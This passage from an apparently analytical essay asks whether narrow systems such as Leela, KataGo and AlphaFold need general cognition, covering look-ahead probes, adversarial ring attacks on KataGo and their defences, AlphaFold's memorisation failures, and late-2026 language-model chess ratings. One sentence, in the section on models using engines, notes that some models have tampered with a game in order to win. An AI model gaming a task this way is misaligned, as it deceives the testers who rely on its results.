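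- *Blocking a connection.* One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues blocked that single connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In over 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.
- *Probing.* A probe slightly more complex than the linear kind identified the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on an untrained network.

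The patching and blocking results are causal, so they are stronger evidence than the probe. They show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often Leela does this in ordinary positions. They also traced only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network further and found more attention heads that take part in look-ahead.

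Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that it solved at some intermediate layer but got wrong in the end. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

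Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is probably sensible in most games but overrode a correct calculation in these puzzles. When they shifted the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected the network's answer on 519 and made it wrong on 129. Leela's play combines look-ahead with rules of thumb, so finding only one of them inside the network isn't enough to predict its move.

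### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have found similar planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks were trained by reinforcement learning and, unlike MuZero, had no component designed to predict the next position.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first evidence of planning from inside a network trained this way, and not just from its behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network's plan is a map of future box movements, which it refines over time. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), parts of the network directly represent a tendency to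 move in a given direction, either soon or later. Showing the network the opening position ten times before it has to move raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%, so it makes some use of the extra computation.

Leela was trained to imitate the results of a search, which may explain why it learned to look ahead. The Sokoban networks had no search to imitate, so imitating a search can't be the only way for a network to learn to plan.

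### Which criteria for general cognition these networks meet

Unlike the huge table of stored moves that Chollet imagined, these networks plan, at least in some positions, and contain concepts that apply to new positions. A narrow system can therefore have a deep understanding of its task, but the three criteria for general cognition concern what it can do or represent beyond that task.

None of these networks meets the *transfer* criterion, because each would need retraining to play another game. These studies did not test whether Leela's network, if retrained, would learn another board game faster than a network starting with random weights. If it did, that would be a weaker kind of transfer, because some of what it had learned about chess would be useful in the other game.

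Nobody in these studies looked for a model of the world beyond the task. The probes tested for concepts such as pins and king safety, and could not have found a representation of, say, a tired opponent. There is still good reason to doubt that one exists, because AlphaZero was trained only on board positions, moves and results. Leela's network outputs only probabilities for moves and results, so Bhaskar and colleagues had to connect it to a separate language model to get explanations in words. They also gave the language model new symbols for the chess pieces, because it already associated words like "bishop" and "knight" with things outside chess, whereas Leela's network was trained only on chess.

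The networks also don't pursue *goals across domains*. AlphaZero's plans have intermediate aims, such as weakening the opposing king's defences, but these all serve winning at chess, and the network has no way to act outside the game.

The second claim in the argument is therefore well supported on transfer and goals. Its support on the model of the world comes mostly from what the networks were trained on, because the internal studies looked only for game concepts.

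### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In a 2019 paper, Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. To judge that efficiency, one has to consider what a system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised. Designers can produce great skill with little intelligence by supplying enough knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or enough practice, as with AlphaZero.

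AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, or about 0.4% as many. By Chollet's standard, AlphaZero is enormously skilled but acquired its skill inefficiently. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people come to chess with years of experience with objects, goals and opponents, and they usually learn from books or a teacher. Chollet's measure would count all of that as part of the human's starting knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure it.

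Self-play is inefficient partly because the network has no teacher. When Schut and colleagues trained student networks on a small set of examples of a concept, the networks needed only 50 passes through the examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes by self-play. The same kind of network can therefore learn quickly from well-chosen examples, but these examples came from a program that had already learned slowly, through self-play.

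The discovery of look-ahead helps explain Leela's existing skill, but it provides little evidence about how quickly Leela could learn something else, which Chollet treats as a separate question. A trained network's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it doesn't get better at chess from one game to the next or learn other games such as shogi.

### Could they have a little general cognition?

One objection is that general cognition comes in degrees. People plan and form abstractions in every part of life, so a network that does these things in chess might have a small amount of general cognition rather than none. Chollet himself treats generality as a spectrum.

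An ability that people use for many tasks can be tied to a single task in a network. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in the chess network Leela that follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights. Blocking the heads that matched the piece making a later move greatly disrupted the network's choice of move. Look-ahead built from parts like these is planning, but it works with the moves of chess pieces and may be of no use for anything else.

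This reply would fail if a chess network's look-ahead turned out to help it learn a different game. The argument from narrow success could then use a weaker premise, that the network has at most a little general cognition. That premise would still be enough to answer Hofstadter, who expected a chess champion to be able to talk about poetry. But it would support only the weaker conclusion that chess requires at most a little general cognition, which leaves open whether another task requires more.

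## Failures of superhuman systems outside familiar positions

People judge game programs by their match results, which measure how well the programs play on average. A program can win nearly all of its games and still handle some kinds of position worse than a beginner would.

*Average performance* weights each situation by how often it comes up, while *worst-case performance* is the result in the situation the system handles worst. Suppose a program loses every game that reaches a certain kind of position, which happens in one game out of 100,000, and wins all the others. Its win rate is 99.999%. If an opponent learns to steer every game into that kind of position, the win rate drops to zero, although the program hasn't changed.

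Evidence of average performance is enough for the argument from narrow success if the conclusion is also about average performance. But in some tasks, a single failure can outweigh many successes, or someone is looking for failures. Showing that such a task doesn't require general cognition would take a narrow system whose worst-case performance is good enough.

### The ring attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, which learns by a method like AlphaZero's and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies,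 but it had no access to the network's weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule to stop KataGo from doing this and trained a new attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

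The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and threatens to capture it by filling the last empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which would open up empty points next to the ring. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

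The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker loses even to amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this, because they rank all players on a single scale.

A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

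The title of a forum post about the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is right if "superhuman" means better than every human under all conditions. KataGo was superhuman only against opponents who didn't use this attack, and OpenAI Five fell short of that standard at Dota 2 for a similar reason.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

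- *Practice positions.* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for up to 17 months.
- *Repeated rounds.* They trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- *A different architecture.* KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional layers had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer instead.

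They then trained a new attacker against each defended program. These are the results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker needed a lot of training relative to its target, mainly because the target, a transformer program, had little training itself. All three attackers won with some form of ring. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search.

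The defences did help somewhat. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the program trained over repeated rounds when that program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this defence much stronger.

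The repeated success of rings is harder to explain. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that a person can defend against all of them in the same way, and that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time. They call a system *human-robust* if there is no point in its play where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard.

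Self-play is the suspected cause, since the transformer was vulnerable too. Both players in a self-play game have the same blind spot, so neither attacks a ring or learns to defend one.

### Proteins with two folds

AlphaFold has no opponent, so its worst cases are unusual proteins. Most tests don't show whether it follows the physics of proteins or relies on resemblance to known structures, because both usually lead to the same prediction. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the two predictions differ.

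Some proteins, called *fold switchers*, can take either of two quite different shapes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two techniques for getting more varied predictions from AlphaFold 2 on 92 fold switchers. The training data probably included both shapes of most of these proteins. Together, the more than 280,000 predictions included both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins, and AlphaFold 3 alone predicted both for 7.

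AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were misleading for proteins with two known shapes. With the most successful technique, about 30% of all predictions matched neither shape, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked predictions.

The programs succeeded on one of seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data. The sample is small, and one of the seven may not switch shapes at all. AlphaFold 2 was also trained to predict one structure per sequence, so missing the second shape doesn't prove that it learned no physics.

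A test on part of the bacterial protein RfaH is more convincing. This part forms helices within the whole protein but folds into flat sheets on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of this part alone, without any related sequences, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. The prediction was wrong for the isolated part but matched a structure AlphaFold 2 had probably seen in training.

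Newer methods have made some progress. Chakravarty and colleagues mention that one, AFSample2, found a shape of a designed protein, Sa1, that all their own attempts had missed. But a January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, finds that deep learning models still tend to predict one dominant shape and often struggle with alternatives.

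### Altered binding sites

On a standard test of how small molecules attach to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, change when a molecule no longer fits the protein.

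One test used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Masters and colleagues replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and compared the models' predictions with physical simulations.

| Replacement amino acids | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61% | all four put ATP in the pocket |
| glycine, the smallest | 42% | all four keep it there |
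| phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | two keep it fully in the pocket, two shift it |
| ones with very different properties | 0% | all four keep it in the original site |

The glycine result is not a clear error, because ATP often stays bound in the simulation too. The models did much worse in the last two rows, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues also ran a wider test on 285 protein–molecule pairs. With each type of replacement, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right.

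The models' input partly explains this, because a database search probably returns the same related sequences and structures after 11 changes.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added more and more chemical groups to glucose to stop it binding to another protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count in its favour. But in their own simulation, glucose with one added group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early.

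### New protein–molecule pairs

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested models on real structures instead of altered ones. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–molecule systems released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. For each system, they measured how closely the pocket and the molecule's position in it resembled anything in the training data.

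AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all became less accurate as the test cases resembled the training data less. They usually found the right pocket on the protein but often placed the molecule wrongly within it. They did better with molecules that appear in many different proteins in the training data, which suggests that more varied examples would help.

Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 additional database entries, which made more of the test cases familiar but didn't seem to improve its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Another version, Boltz-1x, uses physical rules to steer its predictions away from impossible structures. This fixed most of the overlapping atoms and similar faults, but the model was no better at placing unfamiliar molecules.

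A 2026 study, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, is more encouraging. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their experimentally determined positions, even though researchers determined the structures after the models' training cutoffs. However, all the molecules were bound to the same viral protein, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar pockets.

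### Would general cognition prevent these failures?

These systems may fail because they lack an understanding that people have. An amateur who sees that an opponent can capture a ring will defend rings of any size, but KataGo was trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. A chemist knows that ATP can't occupy a space already filled by other atoms. If this explanation is right, more training of the same kind will fix known failures but leave similar ones that are easy to find. A general model as strong as KataGo in ordinary games should be much harder to beat with an unfamiliar trick, because it could reason about what was happening.

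Another explanation is that every system that learns, including people, has exploitable errors. A professional's errors are harder to find because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a person. Tseng and colleagues cite research showing that subtle changes to images can influence human perception as well as neural networks. If this explanation is right, more varied training will make attacks harder but won't eliminate them, and general models will have weaknesses too.

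The Go results partly fit both explanations. Attacks came to require more compute, but the programs never learned to handle rings of stones in general, which people find easy. Language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, so training on many subjects has not been enough to prevent such failures. A better test would be to take a general model that matches KataGo or AlphaFold on familiar cases and see how it performs on unfamiliar ones.

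These systems may lack some understanding, but what they lack need not be general cognition. KataGo lacks a concept about Go that a person could grasp without knowing anything outside the game. The simulations that exposed AlphaFold's errors about ATP calculate forces between atoms and are as narrow as AlphaFold. Equilibrium strategies also protect two-player poker programs without any wider understanding. Better narrow methods could therefore prevent many of these failures.

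General cognition may be more useful against failures that nobody has anticipated. Someone who loses to a strange trick can work out what happened and play differently in the next game, while KataGo's weights stay fixed as it plays. But a narrow program found KataGo's weakness with rings after people had used KataGo for years without exploiting it, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

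## How well general language models play chess

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can write code, discuss protein chemistry and explain the rules of shogi. Its training text probably includes millions of recorded chess games and plenty of advice on how to play. The best language models have improved a lot at chess since 2025 but are still far weaker than engines, which suggests that broad ability is not enough to play at an engine's level.

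### From 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from September 2023, was an early language model that played decent chess. OpenAI designed it to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and it can continue a game written in chess notation. On 15 November 2026, it had a rating of 1,643 on a leaderboard that a single developer maintains, still the highest of any model that doesn't reason in words before answering. GPT-4, which came out six months before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and is better at most other things, had a rating of 6. A program that picks legal moves at random counts as 400 on this scale. GPT-4 is probably below that because 13% of its first attempts at a move are illegal, and repeated illegal moves lose the game.

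Models that reason in words before choosing a move did better. In 2025 Kaggle launched its Game Arena, where language models play games against each other, with a three-day chess exhibition. OpenAI's o3 won, but The Spectator's *LLM chess* described the general standard of play as "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) tested 44 models more systematically, in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. Only reasoning models scored above 50%. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The others lost 72% of their games because they failed to follow instructions, for instance by repeatedly giving an invalid answer. Those that avoided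 this mostly drew, because they couldn't force checkmate even against random moves.

At its medium reasoning setting, o3 won all 30 games. Kolasani and colleagues then matched o3, at its low setting, against an engine with adjustable strength and estimated o3's rating at 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average for people who play there. *ChessArena* (2026), a study of 13 language models over more than 800 games, found that none could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs. That result is now out of date, because more than ten language models rank above Maia-1100 on the single-developer leaderboard, where it has a rating of 1,628.

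### Ratings in late 2026

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had several language models each play a total of 32 games against eight engines, and estimated the models' ratings on the Lichess blitz scale. The single-developer leaderboard uses the Lichess scale for slower, "classical" games. The table shows every language model at its high reasoning setting except Gemini 4 Carbon, which is shown at medium, where its rating is highest.

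| Player | Bhaskar and colleagues | Single-developer leaderboard | Games on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network without search | just under 3,000 | | |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 2,243 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 2,178 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 1,587 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 1,996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 1,867 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 735 | 14 |

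The best language models now play roughly like strong club players. The leaderboard's developer estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2,243 would be about 2,130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, though this conversion is rough. Leela's network is rated nearly 800 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would be expected to score about one point in every hundred games against it. Leela is even stronger when it searches.

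### Why the tests disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least five different ratings in 2026, two of which are in the table. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that it had a rating of 1,869 in April on a leaderboard for reasoning models. Doroshenko's May edition gives 1,511 on the current LLM Chess leaderboard. The lowest rating, 1,149, comes from *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude wrote using a benchmark of the same name.

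Ratings differ between tests partly because each test has its own rating pool. GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, is rated 464 on the single developer's leaderboard and was rated 1,532 on LLM Chess. The bottom of a scale can be especially arbitrary. The developer set random play at 400 because Lichess allows no lower rating, so that number doesn't establish how far random play is below an amateur.

Tests also differ in how they treat illegal moves. In LLM Chess, a model can request a list of legal moves and has three attempts to give a valid answer. On the single-developer leaderboard, a model gets one warning, and a second illegal move loses the game. On that leaderboard, 98.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts are legal. If its errors are independent, it would get through a 40-move game without an illegal attempt only 59% of the time. A test with no second chances would count the other 41% of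 its games as losses, however well it was playing.

The reasoning budget can matter even more. On the single-developer leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium setting and 1,963 at high. The high setting costs about eight times as much per game, which is one reason testers play so few games. Gemini 4 Carbon's 95% confidence interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449 after 13 games. At its high setting, Carbon has played one game and lost it, so its rating there could be anywhere from 1,627 to 2,574.

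GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings, 2,071 and 1,587, are 484 points apart. Luck doesn't seem to be enough to explain this. Kolasani and colleagues calculate the standard error of a rating as

SE = 1 / √(Σ E(1 − E) · (ln 10 / 400)²)

where E is the expected score in each game and the sum covers all the games. For a player rated 2,071 in the 32 games that Bhaskar and colleagues arranged, E(1 − E) adds up to about 3.7. The standard error is then about 90 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1,890 to 2,250. The leaderboard's interval for Sol is 1,416 to 1,758, so the two don't overlap. The weakest of the eight engines had a rating of 1,978, and a player of 1,587 would be expected to score only about 1 point out of 32 against this field. A rating of 2,071 corresponds to about 7.5.

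The difference between the two scales also can't be the main cause, because the two tests' ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 23 points of each other. Something about the conditions must have affected Sol, and Luna even more. Both tests used a setting called "high", but it may not have produced the same amount of reasoning in each. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with Sol often cost more than $15, while the leaderboard lists a cost of at least $1.20. The leaderboard figure leaves out some usage, so this gap only suggests that the amount of reasoning differed. The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results, since Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with how they presented the game.

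### Puzzles with a human baseline

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same positions and no opponent's strength has to be estimated. *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that the research organisation Epoch AI generated with a program, so models could not have found the answers online. Each position has a single best move according to Stockfish, and a model gets credit only for that move.

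Epoch AI published a test of chess puzzles in December 2025. Five people tried 20 puzzles each. The two best, rated 2,400 and 2,035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The best frontier model at the time scored below 40%, about level with the weakest of the five. The models at the top of the late-2026 ratings came out later, so that score doesn't apply to them. In October 2026, Epoch released a revised version of the test and re-ran every model it could.

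The human scores are only rough. A score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and the player rated 2,035 did better than one rated 2,265. The puzzles people received were also somewhat harder than the full set, as models scored 5.4 points lower on them on average. Comparing a person's score with a model's score on all 100 puzzles therefore slightly favors the model.

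### Legal moves and good moves

A language model usually receives a chess position as a line of text. In the standard notation, FEN, each row of the board is a string of letters and digits. The string "r3k2r" means a black rook, three empty squares, a black king, two empty squares and another black rook. To work out whether a rook can move straight up the board, the model has to find the same column in several strings, which is complicated by the fact that one digit can stand for up to eight squares. Diagonals are harder because the column also shifts by one in each row.

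A language model that receives only the moves so far must work out where every piece is as well as choose a move. A reasoning model can write down intermediate positions and check them. Other models must do the whole calculation within the network before they produce the move. A chess engine doesn't have to reconstruct the position, because it stores the exact board and applies the rules to it.

A program can make only legal moves and still play badly. One that picks legal moves at random loses to almost anyone. On the single-developer leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 at the high setting made only legal moves but lost all four of its games, and its rating is 1,164. GPT-5 at the medium setting also made only legal moves, and its rating is 1,085.

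A model can also play well and then break the rules. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a player rated 2,100 on Lichess describes a game in which OpenAI's o4-mini made nearly perfect moves and had the advantage, but lost track of the position after 15 moves. Many recorded games share the same openings, so a model can often play them well without tracking the board accurately. By move 15 the position may be new, and a move that would be natural in similar positions may be illegal because of a single pawn.

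*ChessBench* attributes weak play mainly to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of them and 73% of the time with one. But with the list, the model only had to choose an entry, and it still failed 27% of the time, so some of its failures must have had another cause, perhaps trouble following instructions. *ChessBench* also found that GPT-5.4 was best at following the rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best moves.

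Illegal moves are no longer the main weakness of the strongest models of late 2026. On the single-developer leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts at its high setting are legal 99.7% of the time. In the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, the model avoided a serious mistake (a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 points) in 89% of 1,000 positions from human games. At that rate, it would make four or five serious mistakes in a 40-move game, and a strong engine would need only one or two to win.

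### Queen, a language model joined to a chess network

Language models might play better if they didn't have to learn the board from text. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with Queen, which joins Leela's network to SmolLM3, a small open language model with 3 billion parameters. Leela's network processes the position, and extra attention layers let the language model use Leela's activations for each of the 64 squares as it writes.

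They trained it in three stages.

1. *Learning to read Leela.* The model answered questions about the board, such as which pieces are on a given line or which captures are possible. Later questions were about the position after up to eight further moves. Both original networks stayed fixed, and only the connecting layers and the new symbols for pieces and squares changed. The model located pieces correctly 99.97% of the time, and answered 96% of questions about possible moves and threats in future positions.
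2. *Learning to explain.* It trained on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, each of which recommended a move and gave reasons. The resulting early version had a rating of 1,782.
3. *Learning from its own analysis.* The model suggested three moves in a position and explained the position after each. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, and the model trained on the result. Stockfish supplied a better move when all three were bad, and was used to discard explanations that led to worse play.

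The third stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, in which the network learned to reach conclusions that had previously required a search. After seven rounds, Queen's rating was 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's. It is based on 32 games against engines, with a margin of error of about 160 points by the same formula as before. Results against engines may not carry over to games against people, as Ruoss's chess transformer showed.

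To measure Leela's contribution, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced its network with a written description of the board and repeated the first two training stages. The early version's rating dropped from 1,782 to 514. Another model that lost all 32 of its games also received a rating of 514, so the figure is best read as meaning that the model was too weak to measure with these opponents. The share of tactical puzzles in which it avoided a mistake on the first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. They did not repeat the third stage without Leela because generating the data is expensive. The test therefore shows that the early version needed the network, but not how strong a fully trained Queen would be without it.

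Leela's network was not enough on its own either. When the researchers kept it but skipped the questions about the board, the rating was again 514. A network gains little from another network's chess knowledge if it hasn't been trained to interpret it.

Queen didn't need a general model's knowledge of chess. In another experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with text a program assembled from engine analysis and Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. With this text, the early version was rated 2,115 instead of 1,782, and it was still ahead after three more rounds. Most of Queen's skill seems to come from chess engines, through Leela's activations and Stockfish's corrections.

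Queen may simply copy Leela's move and add a plausible explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions that each had at least five good moves, and Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54% of them. This makes exact copying unlikely, but choosing a different move makes little difference when several are nearly equal. A stricter test would use positions where there is only one good move and Leela misses it.

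Queen's rating is nearly 300 points below that of the Leela network inside it, so some of the network's skill is lost in the conversion to language. Queen's explanations are also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61. The judge may have favoured its own work, but it also scored Gemini above Queen, at 3.30, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

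### Skill and breadth come apart in both directions

Language models, even those that are strong at mathematics, don't play chess as well as engines such as Stockfish, so broad ability doesn't bring engine-level chess with it. This finding is independent of the evidence from engines that superhuman chess doesn't require general ability. If language models had matched Stockfish, engines would still have been narrow, but broad training would have looked like a complete substitute for building them.

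Stockfish plays superhuman chess without being able to read, and later progress in language models cannot change that. The evidence about language models is less permanent, because it applies only to those of 2026. On the single-developer leaderboard, OpenAI's o1 has a rating of 148, o3 has 1,334 and GPT-6 Astra has 1,996. Progress has been uneven, and GPT-5.5 at its high setting has only 378, but the gap to engines could close. If it did, that would show that general ability is one way to reach superhuman chess, though not a necessary one.

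It is also unclear whether a language model that scores 2,200 is applying the same reasoning it uses elsewhere or has learned chess largely as a separate subject from games in its training text. The large gain from longer reasoning suggests the former, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's early success suggests that training on many game records can produce much of the skill. Kolasani and colleagues wanted to use chess to test general reasoning, and a high score from a model trained specially for chess would be misleading for that purpose.

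### When the general model has an engine

A language model that can run programs could send each position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. The combination would be superhuman at chess and could also write a poem about the game, which seems to remove the contrast between skill and breadth.

When a language model plays chess with an engine, the language model recognises that the task is chess, starts the engine and reports the move, but the engine finds the move. Chess organisers make the same distinction for people, who are not allowed to consult an engine during a tournament. Anyone who claims that a general model is superhuman at chess therefore has to say whether it had an engine. Some models have also tampered with a game in order to win, so testers need to control what else a model can access.

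A model that writes its own chess engine is a harder case, because the engine's skill then comes from the model's general ability to program. Textbooks explain alpha-beta search and simple evaluation functions, and both are short enough to write in an afternoon, so a model could plausibly write a program that beats the model itself at chess. Chess is unusually well suited to this approach. The coding agents that tried to predict protein structures had far more trouble when they found no similar structure to start from.

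A chess engine written by such a model would still be narrow. But Chollet credits a chess program's intelligence to its engineer, which in this case would be a general model. New narrow systems would then be cheaper to build for any task that a model can specify exactly and test automatically.

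## What separates closed tasks from open-world tasks

A chess engine and an employee answering a customer's complaint both have to decide what to do next, but only the engine's task is closed. Six features that could matter to a program distinguish the two tasks, and a fully closed task has all six.

- *The relevant state can be written down.* A record of a fixed form holds everything that bears on the decision. For chess, this is where the pieces stand and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved.
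- *The permitted actions are fixed.* The program chooses from a list, or gives an answer of a set form, such as coordinates for every atom.
- *Success is exact and cheap to check.* Everyone who applies the test gets the same result, and applying it costs little.
- *Practice or recorded answers are plentiful.* The program can play millions of games or learn from many solved cases.
- *The rules do not change.* An action has the same effect next year as it had in the training data.
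- *Nothing outside the task affects the result.* No fact missing from the record can turn a good answer into a bad one.

### Six tasks compared

For the office task, suppose a business customer complains that an order arrived late, and an employee of the supplier has to reply.

| Feature | Chess and Go | Poker | StarCraft II | Protein structure | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State can be written down | yes | yes, but part is hidden | yes, but part is hidden | mostly | no |
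| Actions are fixed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Success is exact and cheap to check | yes | yes, but luck blurs it | yes | no, it takes an experiment | no |
| Practice or answers are plentiful | yes | yes | yes, but much of it is useless | about 100,000 structures | partly |
| Rules do not change | yes | yes | until the next update | yes | no |
| Nothing outside matters | yes | yes, if played online | yes | mostly | no |

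Hidden information alone doesn't make a task open-world. Kelly contrasts chess, where players have perfect information, with the real world, where people don't. But poker players lack perfect information too, and equilibrium strategies were enough to beat professionals. The information missing in poker is of a different kind, because a player who holds two cards can list all 1,225 pairs that an opponent might have, while an employee can't list everything that might be bothering a customer.

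Counting the chips gives the exact result of one poker hand, but it takes many hands to show who plays better. Whether anything outside the game matters depends on the setting. In a casino, a player's trembling might reveal something about their cards, while online, opponents have almost nothing to go on except the bets.

StarCraft's publisher occasionally changes the strengths of units, so a program may need retraining after an update. A program can play unlimited practice games, but AlphaStar needed human games to learn much from practice.

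The rules of Go have not changed since KataGo was trained, but opponents found positions with ring-shaped groups of stones that were rare in its training data. Fixed rules therefore don't guarantee that new cases will resemble the training data, especially when someone is looking for exceptions.

For proteins, the sequence gives an incomplete state when the shape also depends on another molecule. For customer complaints, the difficulty is with the recorded answers. The company may have thousands of old replies and know which customers left afterwards, but each record shows only what happened after the reply the company sent. A different reply might have kept the customer.

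### Why the state of the world is hard to write down

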